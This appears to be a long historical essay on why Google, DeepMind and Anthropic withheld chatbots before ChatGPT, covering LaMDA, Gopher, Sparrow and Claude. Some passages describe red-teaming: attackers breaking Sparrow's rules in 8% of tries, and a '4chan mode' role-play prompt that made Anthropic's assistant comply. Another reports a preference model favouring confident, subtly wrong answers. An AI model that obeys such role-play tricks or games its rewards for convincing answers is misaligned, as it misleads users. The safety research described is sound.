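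Gebru said in late 2020 that Google had fired her for refusing to retract the paper and then complaining in an email to colleagues. Google denied firing her and said the research was not rigorous enough. Jeff Dean, the head of research, told staff that she had set conditions for staying and that Google had accepted her resignation. Gebru denied that she had resigned.

Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, accusing her of moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about racial and gender inequality and about Google's treatment of Gebru. Tech Brew (2022) reports that both women lost their jobs after a disagreement over the paper, and that Google disputes this.

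Google's charge against Mitchell could be accurate, but it is unclear whether the company would have looked into her conduct so closely without the dispute. Even by Google's own account, Gebru, a senior researcher, wrote about the dangers of language models, managers told her to withdraw the paper or take her name off it, and she was gone within weeks. Other employees with similar concerns would have noticed. If a safety culture depends on people raising dangers, the episode probably hurt Google's more than holding back Meena helped it.

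Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) said that "after a prominent researcher left" the company had made its review of research papers more consistent and transparent and had assigned specialists to certain sensitive departures. That wording leaves open whether she resigned or was fired. Marian Croak, the new head of Google's AI ethics group, had announced in May 2021 that the group would double in size, but she gave no timeline or funding details. Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee and critic of the company, pointed out that it was promising to double a group it had just "very publicly decimated". A year later, some former members told Tech Brew that they had seen little progress.

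Croak also co-wrote the LaMDA paper, which cites "Stochastic Parrots" among its references on bias. Google's researchers evidently found "Stochastic Parrots" worth citing about a year after the company had called it insufficiently rigorous, though one citation in a long list is not an endorsement.

### Blake Lemoine

Gebru and Mitchell had warned that people would see a mind behind fluent text. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, talked to LaMDA and concluded that it had a mind. He raised this inside Google, which disagreed, and he went public in June 2022. According to Fortune (2022), he said Google put him on leave after he published transcripts of his conversations. Google had fired him by the end of July.

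Lemoine's evidence was a transcript he assembled from several sessions, in which LaMDA's replies described feelings and a fear of being switched off. He told The Washington Post that if he hadn't known what it was, he would have thought it was a child of seven or eight who happened to know physics. "I know a person when I talk to it," he said, as quoted by Futurism.

Google said that ethicists and technologists had reviewed his concerns under the AI Principles and found that the evidence did not support them. It also said he had violated its employment and data-security policies by making the material public.

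Lemoine's transcript is weak evidence of sentience. LaMDA had learned from human conversations, in which people often mention their feelings, and its fine-tuning rewarded replies that people found sensible and interesting. It could also write from almost any point of view. In the Mount Everest experiment, the researchers gave it one opening line as the mountain, and raters judged 91% of its replies to be in character. When a user asked about all the exclamation points, it wrote, "I am extremely excited when people visit me." Few readers would take this as evidence that LaMDA was excited. To show that the statements about fear were different, Lemoine would have needed evidence beyond the words themselves. This doesn't prove that LaMDA had no experiences, but a system without any could have produced the same transcript.

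If Lemoine was mistaken about LaMDA, some of Assistant's users could presumably make the same mistake, since he was an engineer who knew how it worked. Thoppilan and colleagues had written in January that people might attribute a personality to such systems, and that somebody could exploit this to deceive or manipulate users. Lemoine also raised concerns similar to some of Gebru and Mitchell's. He said LaMDA was biased against some races and religions, and that its developers could not see the problem because they had never been poor or lived in communities of colour.

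He also said that Google had considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its May 2022 conference but dropped the plan when his conclusions caused controversy inside the company. He is the only named source for this account, which makes his own role in the story more important. At that conference, Google did announce a way for outsiders to try LaMDA, so his conclusions may have affected how open that access was.

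### AI Test Kitchen

Google called the new app AI Test Kitchen. Quartz reported that, after testing it with thousands of employees, the company planned to invite selected academics, researchers and policymakers. According to BigDATAwire, Pichai admitted that LaMDA could still produce inaccurate or offensive replies, but said that "we need people to experience the technology and provide feedback". OpenAI had been giving much the same reason for releasing its models.

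SiliconANGLE's *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app* (2022) reported that on 25 August 2022 Google began letting small groups of the American public try LaMDA, its chatbot, through the app. People had to register, and Engadget's *Google is taking reservations to talk to its supposedly-sentient chatbot* lists the three activities they could choose from. In the first, a user named a place and LaMDA offered ways to imagine exploring it. In the second, LaMDA broke a goal into smaller tasks. The third was a conversation limited to the subject of dogs. When the app reached New Zealand that October, Google (2022) said that its red team, people who try to make a model misbehave, had found harmful outputs that were easy to miss.

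The narrow choice of subjects made serious harm much less likely, but it also limited what Google could learn. OpenAI's customers had used GPT-3 in ways its staff had not expected, and a conversation about dogs would reveal little about what people might ask a general chatbot to do. Still, this was the kind of limited public demonstration the Meena team had wanted in 2020, and Google could probably have tried something similar then without much risk.

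### Caution or self-interest

Google had written its principles and set up its reviews before it had a chatbot worth releasing, and it used them to block other products. Pichai wanted De Freitas and Shazeer to stay, but he accepted the risk of losing them rather than promise a release. These facts are hard to explain if Google's talk of safety was only a cover for commercial interests.

Until ChatGPT appeared, Google did not have to choose between protecting users and protecting its business, because waiting shielded users from a flawed product and a very profitable company from embarrassment. A small company such as OpenAI had much less to lose and needed to attract customers. Google told the Journal that it had to be more careful than smaller startups. That is a reasonable position for a company with so many users, but an established company that mainly feared losing its advantage would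 say the same thing.

It is also unclear what LaMDA would have had to achieve for Google to release it. Thoppilan and colleagues left the question of how safe a model needed to be for different uses to future work. Without a standard set in advance, executives could keep refusing a release even as the scores improved, or approve one without any improvement.

Google kept its chatbots inside the company but was far less cautious about publishing research, and so told competitors a good deal about how to build them. This makes sense if the aim was to avoid harm from Google's own products, but it did little to prevent a race. In November 2022 Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research, admitted that the excitement over other companies' AI was "a little bit annoying sometimes", since Google had developed much of the technology. "We're not in this to get the 'likes' and the clicks, right?"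 he said, in an interview carried by MarketBeat (2023).

In February 2023, about ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, Google announced Bard, a chatbot based partly on LaMDA. The company said that it often reassessed its conditions for releasing products and that, with so much excitement about the technology, it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. One safety argument for this change is that a second chatbot adds less danger once a rival's is widely available. OpenAI had reasoned similarly about the later versions of GPT-2. But Bard's users would still encounter errors, which were among Google's reasons for holding LaMDA back. Nemade is convinced that Google would have continued to hold the technology back if OpenAI had not pressured it to act, and he is probably right. Google's concern about safety seems to have been sincere, but it kept its chatbots internal only until someone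 else offered the public a good one.

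## DeepMind, 2020 to 2022: delayed papers and the attempt to gain independence

DeepMind finished training Gopher, a language model larger than GPT-3, in December 2020 but published nothing about it for a year. During that year, DeepMind also lost a long negotiation with its owner, Google, over who would control DeepMind's technology.

### What the founders wanted from Google

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for about $500 million, although Facebook had offered more. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told TIME that he chose Google partly because it was "very happy to accept" DeepMind's ethical red lines, which came to include surveillance and weapons. Google also promised an ethics board, but the public never learned who sat on it. The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021) mentions an earlier Economist report that this board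 would own any AGI DeepMind created. When TIME asked Hassabis whether the board existed, he said he couldn't answer because it was "all confidential".

A promise like this is hard to enforce. Google owned DeepMind, so it could replace the managers or put the technology to uses they opposed, and a secret board had no obvious way to stop it. The founders therefore wanted legal protection. Parmy Olson broke the story in The Wall Street Journal in May 2021. Her sources said the founders had suggested the legal structure of a nonprofit, reasoning that such powerful AI "shouldn't be controlled by a single corporate entity".

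Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), describes a more determined attempt to make DeepMind independent. According to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), Mallaby writes that Hassabis and his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman got the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards it. Lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to let DeepMind go. But DeepMind lost £477 million (about $660 million) in 2019, and at that rate Hoffman's money would have lasted only about eighteen months.

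Google called off the talks, and DeepMind told its staff in late April 2021. Google argued that a nonprofit structure made no sense after it had put so much money into the company. This was a fair point, since OpenAI's investors accepted limits on their control before they invested, whereas DeepMind was asking Google to give up control it had already bought. Olson reported that a board of mostly senior Google executives, the Advanced Technology Review Council, would oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work. This was probably the same council that settled hard cases under Google's AI Principles. DeepMind's spokesperson said only that the two companies had explored different structures over the years and that DeepMind kept its "operational autonomy".

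The talks almost certainly took place, since Hassabis did not deny them to TIME. The founders' motives are less certain, because Olson relied on unnamed people and Mallaby interviewed Hassabis, who has an interest in how the story sounds. People who run a laboratory may also want independence simply because its owner keeps asking for products. Mallaby told Axios of a "classic criticism" that Hassabis is so consumed with winning the race that it distorts DeepMind's mission. Independence would have freed DeepMind from Google's commercial pressure, but DeepMind would have needed another source of money, as OpenAI had when it turned to Microsoft.

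After the attempt to gain independence failed, DeepMind's managers could be cautious only as long as Google allowed it. When TIME asked Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, what would happen if they and Alphabet disagreed, she said, "We haven't had that issue yet." In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its own research group, Google Brain, to speed up its work on AI, as Alba and Love (2023) reported in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*. Hassabis ran the merged laboratory until August 2026, when he became its chairman, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Engineers told Fortune, for *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (2026), that they feared the separation between DeepMind and Google was breaking down, though Google disputes this.

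### What DeepMind had in Gopher

Gopher was the largest of six models that Rae and colleagues compared on 152 tasks. Other language models had published results on 124 of these, and Gopher beat the best result on 100. It did especially well on reading and factual knowledge. On a reading test for high-school students, it answered 71.6% of questions correctly, compared with 47.9% for the best earlier language model and 69.4% for people recruited online. Its gains were much smaller in mathematics and logic, and on high-school mathematics it did worse than some of DeepMind's smaller models.

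Another test, MMLU, has multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Gopher scored 60.0%, compared with 43.9% for GPT-3 and an estimated 89.8% for human experts. In September 2021 a group of competitive forecasters predicted, on average, that the best model would score 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023. A straight line between those two points reaches 60% around December 2022, two years after DeepMind had trained Gopher. The forecasts were too low partly because the forecasters didn't know that Gopher already existed.

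Gopher could also hold a conversation when its developers gave it a written description of a polite, knowledgeable assistant to play. It explained cell biology reasonably well, but it also claimed that Naomi Osaka had won the 2021 US Open, that no South American country speaks French, and that it had no uncertainty about its answers. The tournament took place after Gopher's training data ended, so Gopher had no information about the winner and should not have answered confidently. Other DeepMind researchers had Gopher write provocative messages to the chatbot version of itself, which responded with insults and discriminatory jokes. DeepMind had a chatbot that was often impressive but could not be trusted, much as Google did with LaMDA.

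### The missing year

Gopher dates from December 2020, according to its model card (a standard summary of what a model is and how people should use it). DeepMind (2021) announced it on 8 December 2021. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *DeepMind's Gopher more powerful than GPT-3* noted that the model was already a year old. The model card gives no reason for the delay.

Some of the year probably went on ordinary research. Testing six models on 152 tasks takes time, and the team discovered that it had stored Gopher's parameters in a number format so coarse that rounding erased many of the small updates made during training. The team was still working on the paper in the second half of 2021, because it includes comparisons with rival models released then.

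DeepMind may also have waited for its study of the risks, which it published on the same day. Work on that study ran from autumn 2020 to summer 2021, so waiting for it would explain part of the delay but not the last few months.

Preventing misuse is a weaker explanation. DeepMind never intended to let outsiders use Gopher, so they couldn't have misused it whenever the paper appeared. Holding back the paper could only keep information from people able to build such a model themselves, and in 2021 those were mostly rival laboratories. The most useful thing they could learn was that larger models were still getting better, as Rae told reporters at the launch. But no document or witness shows that DeepMind delayed the paper to keep that from rivals.

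### Twenty-one risks

The companion study, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), sorts 21 risks into six areas.

| Area | Number of risks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | 4 | The model works less well for some social groups |
| Information hazards | 3 | It reveals, or correctly guesses, private facts |
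| Misinformation | 3 | It gives bad medical or legal advice |
| Malicious uses | 4 | Fraudsters use it to write personalised scams |
| Human-computer interaction | 3 | People trust it too much because it seems human |
| Automation, access and environment | 4 | It makes some jobs worse |

For each risk, the authors noted whether anyone had observed it or they only anticipated it. They also asked where it came from, because that can suggest a remedy. For example, a model leaks private data because the data was in its training text, so developers can remove it before training. But a remedy for one risk can make another worse. Filtering out toxic language can make a model worse at handling the language of some minority groups, because filters tend to remove harmless text about them too.

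Weidinger and colleagues cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", the paper at the centre of Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru, and covered much of the same ground, but they asked a more comfortable question. Gebru and her co-authors had asked whether language models were getting too big. DeepMind's researchers assumed that such models would be built and tried to help laboratories build them responsibly, without trying to judge whether the benefits outweighed the harms.

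They also left out superintelligence and any danger that depended on abilities several years away, though DeepMind's founders had worried about those dangers for a decade. The omission is defensible in a study meant to guide work on existing models, but it makes the 21 risks a poor guide to what DeepMind's staff feared.

The longer-term worry appears instead in the Gopher paper, as a reason for building language models. Rae and colleagues wrote that developing safe AI was a central motivation of their work. They hoped people could supervise very capable systems through conversation, for instance by having two models argue opposite sides of a question while a person judges. On this view, safety research needs highly capable models, because a model has to be able to follow an argument before it can take part in one. Anthropic's founders made a similar case for training their own models. Both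 arguments have the same weakness, which is that the capable models exist whether or not the safety methods work.

### Sparrow

DeepMind took a step towards that kind of supervision in September 2022 with Sparrow, a chatbot for answering questions. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team built Sparrow from Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, and wrote 23 rules for the chatbot. One rule forbade threats, another forbade financial advice, and another forbade claiming to have feelings or opinions. The last would have prohibited most of what persuaded Blake Lemoine that LaMDA was a person.

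Participants in the study read unfinished conversations and picked the best of several possible replies. They also tried to talk Sparrow into breaking one assigned rule, then recorded whether it had. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT, but scored Sparrow's replies both on how much people would like them and on whether they broke a given rule. They tested the improved version with people, collected more judgments and repeated the process.

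The separate rules were the main novelty. When a rater marks a reply as a threat rather than simply "unsafe", the developers learn what was wrong with it, so they can train against threats and assign more people to look for them.

Sparrow could also search Google and show an extract from a web page next to its answer. When it did this for factual questions, raters judged the answer plausible and supported by the extract 78% of the time. A supported answer could still be wrong, because the web page itself could be false.

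Participants who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. This is a rate under deliberate attack, so ordinary users would presumably see fewer violations. But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance, the chance of at least one success in ten would be:

1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 57%

DeepMind did not release Sparrow. Glaese and colleagues had chosen the rules to test their method, and wrote that the rules would "require substantial expansion and refinement before real-world usage". They had also found that training a model to follow rules could worsen some biases. A model can favour one group across thousands of replies without breaking a rule in any of them, and the raters judged only individual conversations.

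Hassabis told TIME that DeepMind was considering a "private beta" of Sparrow in 2023. The magazine attributed the delay to work on features that ChatGPT lacked, such as citing sources, and quoted him as saying, "It's right to be cautious on that front." Sparrow could already cite sources, so presumably he wanted it to do so more reliably. In March 2023, Axios still expected a wider release that year (*AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky*, 2023), but it never happened.

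### Who reviewed the papers

Ibrahim chaired DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee. *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022) describes the company's approach to ethical review and reports that the committee met every two weeks to evaluate projects, papers and collaborations. The Next Web (2023) reported that the committee's members included machine-learning researchers, ethicists, engineers, and safety, security and policy staff. They could suggest changes to research or ask for outside advice. If they disagreed, DeepMind's executives decided.

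This resembled Google's own review and had the same limitation, since everyone with a vote worked for the company. DeepMind sometimes consulted outsiders. Colin Murdoch, its chief business officer, said in IoT World Today's *AI Summit 2022* (2022) that external experts had reviewed AlphaFold, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins. DeepMind then made AlphaFold widely available, so its reviews did not always lead it to keep its work secret.

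The review did not cover everything. In the documentation for Gopher's training data, the researchers answered "No" when asked whether there had been any ethical review of how they collected it. An ethics committee did check Sparrow's study design, including participants' pay.

The best-documented case is Chinchilla. Many laboratories had been following OpenAI's advice to use most of any extra computing power for larger models. DeepMind found that model size and training data should grow about equally, so a laboratory with ten times the computing power should increase each roughly 3.2 times. Chinchilla did better than Gopher with a quarter of the parameters and about the same amount of computing.

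Any laboratory could use this result to get a stronger model for the same money. Hassabis told TIME that DeepMind's ethics board had discussed whether publishing it would be unethical, because less scrupulous companies might build powerful models without proper safeguards. DeepMind published it in early 2022, partly because, he said, "we weren't the only people to know". That is reasonable if the others were about to publish anyway, but if they were keeping the result to themselves, DeepMind gave everyone else knowledge that only a few laboratories had.

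### Caution or competition

Keeping Gopher and Sparrow inside the company fits DeepMind's stated concern about harm. It also cost DeepMind very little, because Google funded it and it had no customers waiting for a chatbot. OpenAI would have given up revenue by making the same choice with GPT-3.

The papers are better evidence of whether DeepMind was protecting its lead. The Gopher paper describes the network and the mix of training data in detail, and warns other developers about the rounding mistake. On the same day, DeepMind published RETRO, a method that lets a model look up relevant passages while it writes. RETRO had 7 billion parameters and used less than a tenth of GPT-3's training computation, but performed about as well. DeepMind is unlikely to have published all this, and then Chinchilla, if it was determined to stay ahead, though it might still have welcomed a year's head start.

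In the forum post *Hooray for stepping out of the limelight*, a safety advocate suspected that DeepMind was leaving research unpublished and applauded this, arguing that publication feeds an arms race. By that reasoning, Gopher's delay was useful even if DeepMind's motive was to hide its results from rivals, and publishing Chinchilla was a mistake.

Hassabis himself was moving towards more secrecy. Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, dates his interview with Hassabis to November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT's release, so Hassabis's advice there against "moving fast and breaking things" was not a response to ChatGPT's success. In the resulting article, Hassabis also complained of "freeloaders", including nation states, who read other people's research and contribute none, and he suggested that open publication might soon have to end. Secrecy addresses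 both the safety problem of governments copying dangerous methods and the commercial problem of companies copying profitable ones. Months after ChatGPT's release, the competitive motive was explicit. "This is wartime," Hassabis told Mallaby, in a remark quoted in a LessWrong *Book review* of the biography, and he accused OpenAI and Microsoft of having "parked the tanks on the lawn".

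## Anthropic in 2022: the decision not to release Claude

At OpenAI, Dario Amodei had wanted to build GPT-3 quickly and then delay its release, but the company did not wait. He and his colleagues lost confidence in OpenAI's leaders and left to found Anthropic. By 2022 he was running the new company and could follow his own plan. Anthropic built a chatbot called Claude and did not release it to the public until March 2023, after ChatGPT had become famous.

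### When Claude existed

Sources differ on when Claude was first trained and used in 2022. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, says that friends and family were using a version through Slack in early 2022. In *Core views on AI safety* (8 March 2023), Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first version "in the spring of 2022". An automated summary by Summify of co-founder Tom Brown's interview on the Lightcone Podcast, *Anthropic Co-founder* (2025), puts the Slack version in the middle of the year. TIME's 2024 profile of Anthropic places both the end of training and the decision not to release Claude in the summer.

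Some of this disagreement is probably about what counts as Claude. Anthropic's staff retrained their assistant roughly once a week for a while, so it had no single finishing date. Friends could have tried an early version in February, the company could have trained what it later called the first Claude in April or May, and Amodei could have decided what to do with it in July. But the accounts still conflict on whether the same training run ended in spring or summer, and Mann and Brown contradict each other about Slack unless they mean different versions. Even on the latest of these dates, Anthropic had Claude at least two months before ChatGPT came out.

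### A helpful and harmless assistant

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, April 2022) is the best record of what staff knew. It describes a 52-billion-parameter assistant, less than a third the size of GPT-3, that was probably an early form of Claude or its direct predecessor.

The team used reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind ChatGPT. They paid crowdworkers, people who do small tasks online, to talk to the assistant, which offered two replies at each turn. In some conversations the workers asked for help and picked the more helpful reply. In others they tried to provoke it and picked the more harmful one. The network that predicted these choices, called a preference model, gave every reply a score. If reply A scores higher than reply B by an amount Δ, the predicted chance that a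 person prefers A is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−Δ)

Equal scores mean an even chance of being chosen, a lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 2 means 88%. These predictions matched people's actual choices well. For about five weeks, the team showed the workers improved versions and used their new choices to update both networks.

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted, since helping somebody plan a bank robbery is harmful. A preference model trained mainly on one of these qualities scored much worse than chance on the other. Training on both kinds of conversation largely solved this, especially in larger models. An assistant trained only to be helpful was far easier to provoke into harmful replies.

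Anthropic's staff could see that people would want to use the assistant they had built. They hired professional writers to play the assistant, and crowdworkers preferred the model's replies to the writers' about 57% of the time. Bai and his colleagues warned that this result might not carry over to real tasks, and nobody in the comparison was trying to trip the model up. They also found that the assistant's training method improved larger models' results on most standard tests, and wrote that models trained this way would probably be "more user-friendly and deployable" than models that were not.

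Anthropic's researchers also knew of faults in how the assistant was trained. Crowdworkers did little fact-checking and often preferred replies containing web addresses that did not work. In one test, the preference model strongly favoured a confident, subtly wrong explanation of American presidential elections over an honest admission of ignorance. An assistant trained on such scores may learn to give convincing answers rather than correct ones. The researchers and crowdworkers also agreed on the better reply only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

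### The red-teaming study

That September, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues described the provocations in much more detail in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). They collected 38,961 attacks from 324 American crowdworkers, who tried to make an assistant say harmful things without knowing which version they were talking to. Each attacker rated the attempt from 0 to 4, and a preference model scored the assistant's worst reply. They tested four kinds of assistant, each at 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters.

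| Kind of assistant | Attacks | Effect of size on the harmlessness score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model, shown one example conversation | 5,152 | No clear trend |
| Model shown 14 examples of good behaviour | 21,957 | No clear trend |
| Same model, offering the two least harmful of 16 replies | 3,981 | No clear trend, but the hardest to attack overall |
| Model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback | 7,871 | Harder to attack as it grew |

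The 14 examples made no significant difference. This surprised the researchers, because the same examples had worked well in earlier tests with a fixed list of prompts. Evidently, a model can pass a fixed test and still fail when a person is trying to make it fail. Choosing among 16 replies worked best, though often because the assistant dodged the question. At the largest model size, the version trained with human feedback scored as well as this method.

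That last result needs some caution because the researchers trained this version to score well on the preference model and then measured its safety with a preference model. The attackers' own ratings showed no clear improvement with size, but those ratings are also uncertain, since reviewers of a sample of the conversations often disagreed about which attacks had succeeded. Attackers thought they had succeeded about 35% of the time, but around 70% of the attacks were on the two weaker kinds of assistant, so the figure isn't the failure rate of anything Anthropic would have released.

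Staff also found problems that hundreds of crowdworkers had missed. When staff told the assistant trained with human feedback to enter "4chan mode", named after a forum notorious for offensive posts, it did. No crowdworker had asked for malicious code, although the models' training data included some Python. When a crowdworker asked how to build a bomb, Ganguli and colleagues weren't sure the worker could tell whether the instructions were accurate.

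Anthropic had a likeable assistant that usually resisted provocation, and good reason to think its tests were missing problems. That could justify more testing before a release, but it could equally justify a small release, since outsiders would presumably have found the role-playing trick quickly. The researchers noted that models of this type were already in use elsewhere.

### The reasons Anthropic has given

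TIME reported that Anthropic held Claude back for two reasons: it wanted to do more safety testing, and it did not want to start a race. The first reason would delay a release only until the test results were good enough, but the second would delay it until someone else had released something similar, whatever the tests showed.

In March 2023 Anthropic wrote that it had "decided to prioritize using [Claude] for safety research rather than public deployments", and that it was now deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. This explanation appears in a passage about research that makes AI more capable, which the company said it generally kept private to avoid speeding up progress. Anthropic did not mention a test that Claude had needed to pass, or what the company had lost by delaying the release.

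Amodei gave a different account in February 2026, on a podcast hosted by the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath. According to NDTV, he said Anthropic had worried that a release would "kick off an arms race and not give us enough time" to build such systems safely. The fear was much the same as in 2023, but he added that the world had probably "gained a few months" and that the decision had cost Anthropic heavily. He presented it, along with policy positions that had angered the company's chip suppliers, as part of a case for trusting Anthropic.

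That October Amodei answered Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticised the company's response to a backlash over its leaked AI safety bill. *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Amodei listed nine decisions that had cost Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. One was delaying the general sale of its Mythos-class models while it waited for its own safeguards against cyberattacks to improve. In 2022, by its own account, Anthropic waited for public models to catch up before releasing Claude.

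Amodei also said that Anthropic's strategy had always been a "race to the top", in which a responsible company raises the standard for everyone, and that this works only if the company is at the frontier. The 2023 essay made part of this argument, warning that too much caution would leave safety researchers studying outdated systems. But a company can study a frontier model without selling it, and in 2023 Anthropic was still presenting restraint about public demonstrations as part of its approach. Fortune (2026) quoted Amodei as saying that if Anthropic sat on the sidelines, "we’re just going to lose and stop existing as a company". Holding back had been easier in 2022, when Claude had no paying customers.

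### Whether Anthropic was ready to launch

A less flattering explanation is that Anthropic could not have launched Claude properly. According to Summify's summary of the Brown interview, Anthropic delayed the release because it was uncertain how Claude would affect society and because its serving infrastructure, the computers and software needed to answer many users at once, was underdeveloped. The second reason is credible because a co-founder has little to gain by making the decision look less principled, although the wording may not be Brown's.

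Amodei said that Anthropic was free to release its model once another company had started the race. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, but Anthropic didn't release Claude until more than three months later. Fear of starting a race can't explain that delay. Anthropic presumably spent the time testing Claude and building a product, and it would have had to do the same work before a 2022 release. If that work took about three months, a decision in July to launch would have led to a release around October.

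Weak infrastructure doesn't explain why Anthropic didn't try a smaller release, such as one with a waiting list. OpenAI had started selling access to GPT-3 to approved applicants in 2020, and in August 2022 even Google began letting small groups try LaMDA. Both explanations are probably true. Anthropic had only dozens of employees, most of whom had come to do research, so they would have found it fairly easy to agree that the public should wait for Claude.

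### The disputed promise about the frontier

Some people came away from talks with Amodei believing that Anthropic had promised much more than one delay. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, understood that it had committed not to "meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The writer Gwern Branwen recalled discussing this with Amodei in late October 2022, about a month before ChatGPT. As he understood it, Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but release only second-best ones, and would let others move first.

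These recollections became controversial in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and advertised it as the most intelligent model available. Evan Hubinger, a researcher who had joined the company in 2023, denied that there had been a commitment in the comments on *Anthropic AI made the right call*, a forum post defending the release. He had talked regularly with senior staff before joining and had never heard of one. He attributed the belief to "an honest miscommunication coupled to a game of telephone". He said staff had told people they wanted to think carefully about when to release models, which he had always taken as a general thought about strategy. Another participant replied that a different Anthropic employee had confidently described the understanding as widespread in 2022. Hubinger said he had seen that employee's message and it did not mean that.

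People who believe Anthropic made a commitment are relying on memories of conversations, and the company's own essay from March 2023 gives Hubinger some support. In it, Anthropic wrote that it planned to make "externally legible commitments" about developing more capable models, which suggests that it did not think it had made them yet. But Moskovitz and Branwen described similar policies, and Anthropic's treatment of the first Claude fits their descriptions. Most likely this was a real strategy in 2022, and Amodei made it sound more binding than he was prepared to treat it. It is impossible to tell from the recollections whether he intended that.

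One commenter pointed out that a company can benefit from seeming more cautious than it is without lying, by leaving a convenient misunderstanding uncorrected. This is a fair worry about a company that was raising money and recruiting among people who feared a race. Another found it implausible that any business with hundreds of staff and billions of dollars of investment would keep such a promise for long. That objection is easy to make in hindsight. In 2022, before ChatGPT, the commercial pressure was much weaker, and the people who believed the promise had just watched Anthropic withhold a product.

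### Whether waiting slowed the race

Amodei's estimate of a few months depends on a simple calculation:

time gained = date of ChatGPT's release − earliest date Anthropic could have released Claude

Waiting gained three months if Anthropic could have launched on 1 September, but nothing if it could not have launched before December. The calculation also assumes that Claude would have set off the same rush as ChatGPT. It might have, but ChatGPT's success seems to have surprised OpenAI, according to a news report that Willison summarised in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*. A little-known startup that could serve only a few users might have attracted much less attention.

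Claude may also have hastened ChatGPT without being released. In a forum discussion of Anthropic's essay, one participant estimated a chance of about 30% that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT in large part because someone had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. This is unproven but plausible, since friends and family were reportedly using Claude, anyone could read the April paper, and OpenAI reportedly released ChatGPT mainly to avoid being upstaged. But OpenAI had finished training the underlying model in early 2022 and already had its own version of the training method, so it did not need Anthropic to show that such a chatbot was possible. Claude is therefore more likely to have affected the timing of ChatGPT than the idea for it.

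Even if the suggestion is true, releasing Claude would not have been better, because a public launch would have shown every competitor what to build, while a rumour might hurry only one. A leak is a stronger argument against building frontier models at all than against withholding them, because their capabilities are hard to keep secret. That argument is more awkward for Anthropic, whose founders started it largely because they thought safety research required such models.

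Anthropic also published a good part of how it built Claude, including its training method and red-team attack data, as safety research. In 2023 it acknowledged that such research is often commercially valuable. OpenAI probably learned little from these publications, but developers with less experience training models with human feedback could have learned a lot.

*Anthropic AI made the right call* argues the opposite, that holding back can intensify a race. If OpenAI alone has the best model, investors expect it to charge monopoly prices and give it enormous sums. If several companies have comparable models, each can expect lower profits, and the money is split between them. The post accepts that more competitors might make an agreement to stop harder to reach, but argues that no such agreement was coming anyway and that governments would have to impose any pause. This argument is weak because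 it assumes the total amount of money stays roughly fixed. By February 2026, four large American companies were releasing new models every couple of months, according to Fortune, and investors were still investing billions. The argument also applies poorly to 2022, when no public chatbot had a lead that releasing Claude could have reduced.

Amodei called the decision "very commercially expensive" and said that Anthropic had "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI". He may be right, since the first chatbot to become famous had an obvious advantage, but he was judging the loss in hindsight. According to the report Willison summarised, ChatGPT had more than 30 million users after two months. Almost nobody would have predicted that in the summer of 2022, and Anthropic's infrastructure could hardly have handled so many users. The loss Amodei knowingly accepted was therefore much smaller than the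 one he later described. He also had a reason to stress the size of the loss, because giving up more revenue is better evidence of sincerity. The decision did not cripple Anthropic, and by early 2026 Amodei was talking about how to keep a "10x revenue curve" going.

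## GPT-4 inside OpenAI, August to November 2022

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, around the time Anthropic decided not to release Claude, and released it to the public the following March. By the end of October, OpenAI had shown GPT-4 to Bill Gates, let selected customers try it and recruited outsiders to red-team it. At least one member of OpenAI's board had reportedly seen only a demonstration of it by then.

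"Finished training" almost certainly refers to the first stage of training, before OpenAI adjusted the model's behaviour. In the system card, a document on GPT-4's risks published with the launch, OpenAI mostly compares GPT-4-early, which followed instructions but had few safeguards, with GPT-4-launch, the version released to the public.

### Forecasting what GPT-4 could do

To forecast GPT-4's average error, staff used a version of the scaling laws that they set out in the *GPT-4 Technical Report*:

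L(C) = a × C^b + c

C is computing power, and b is negative, so the first term shrinks as C grows. The constant c is the error that would remain no matter how much computing power OpenAI used, since no model can guess every next word. Staff fitted the three constants using much smaller models.

OpenAI also tried to forecast a practical skill. It used HumanEval, a set of exercises in writing short Python programs, and measured how often its smaller models solved each one. The pass rates roughly followed this rule:

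−average of log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

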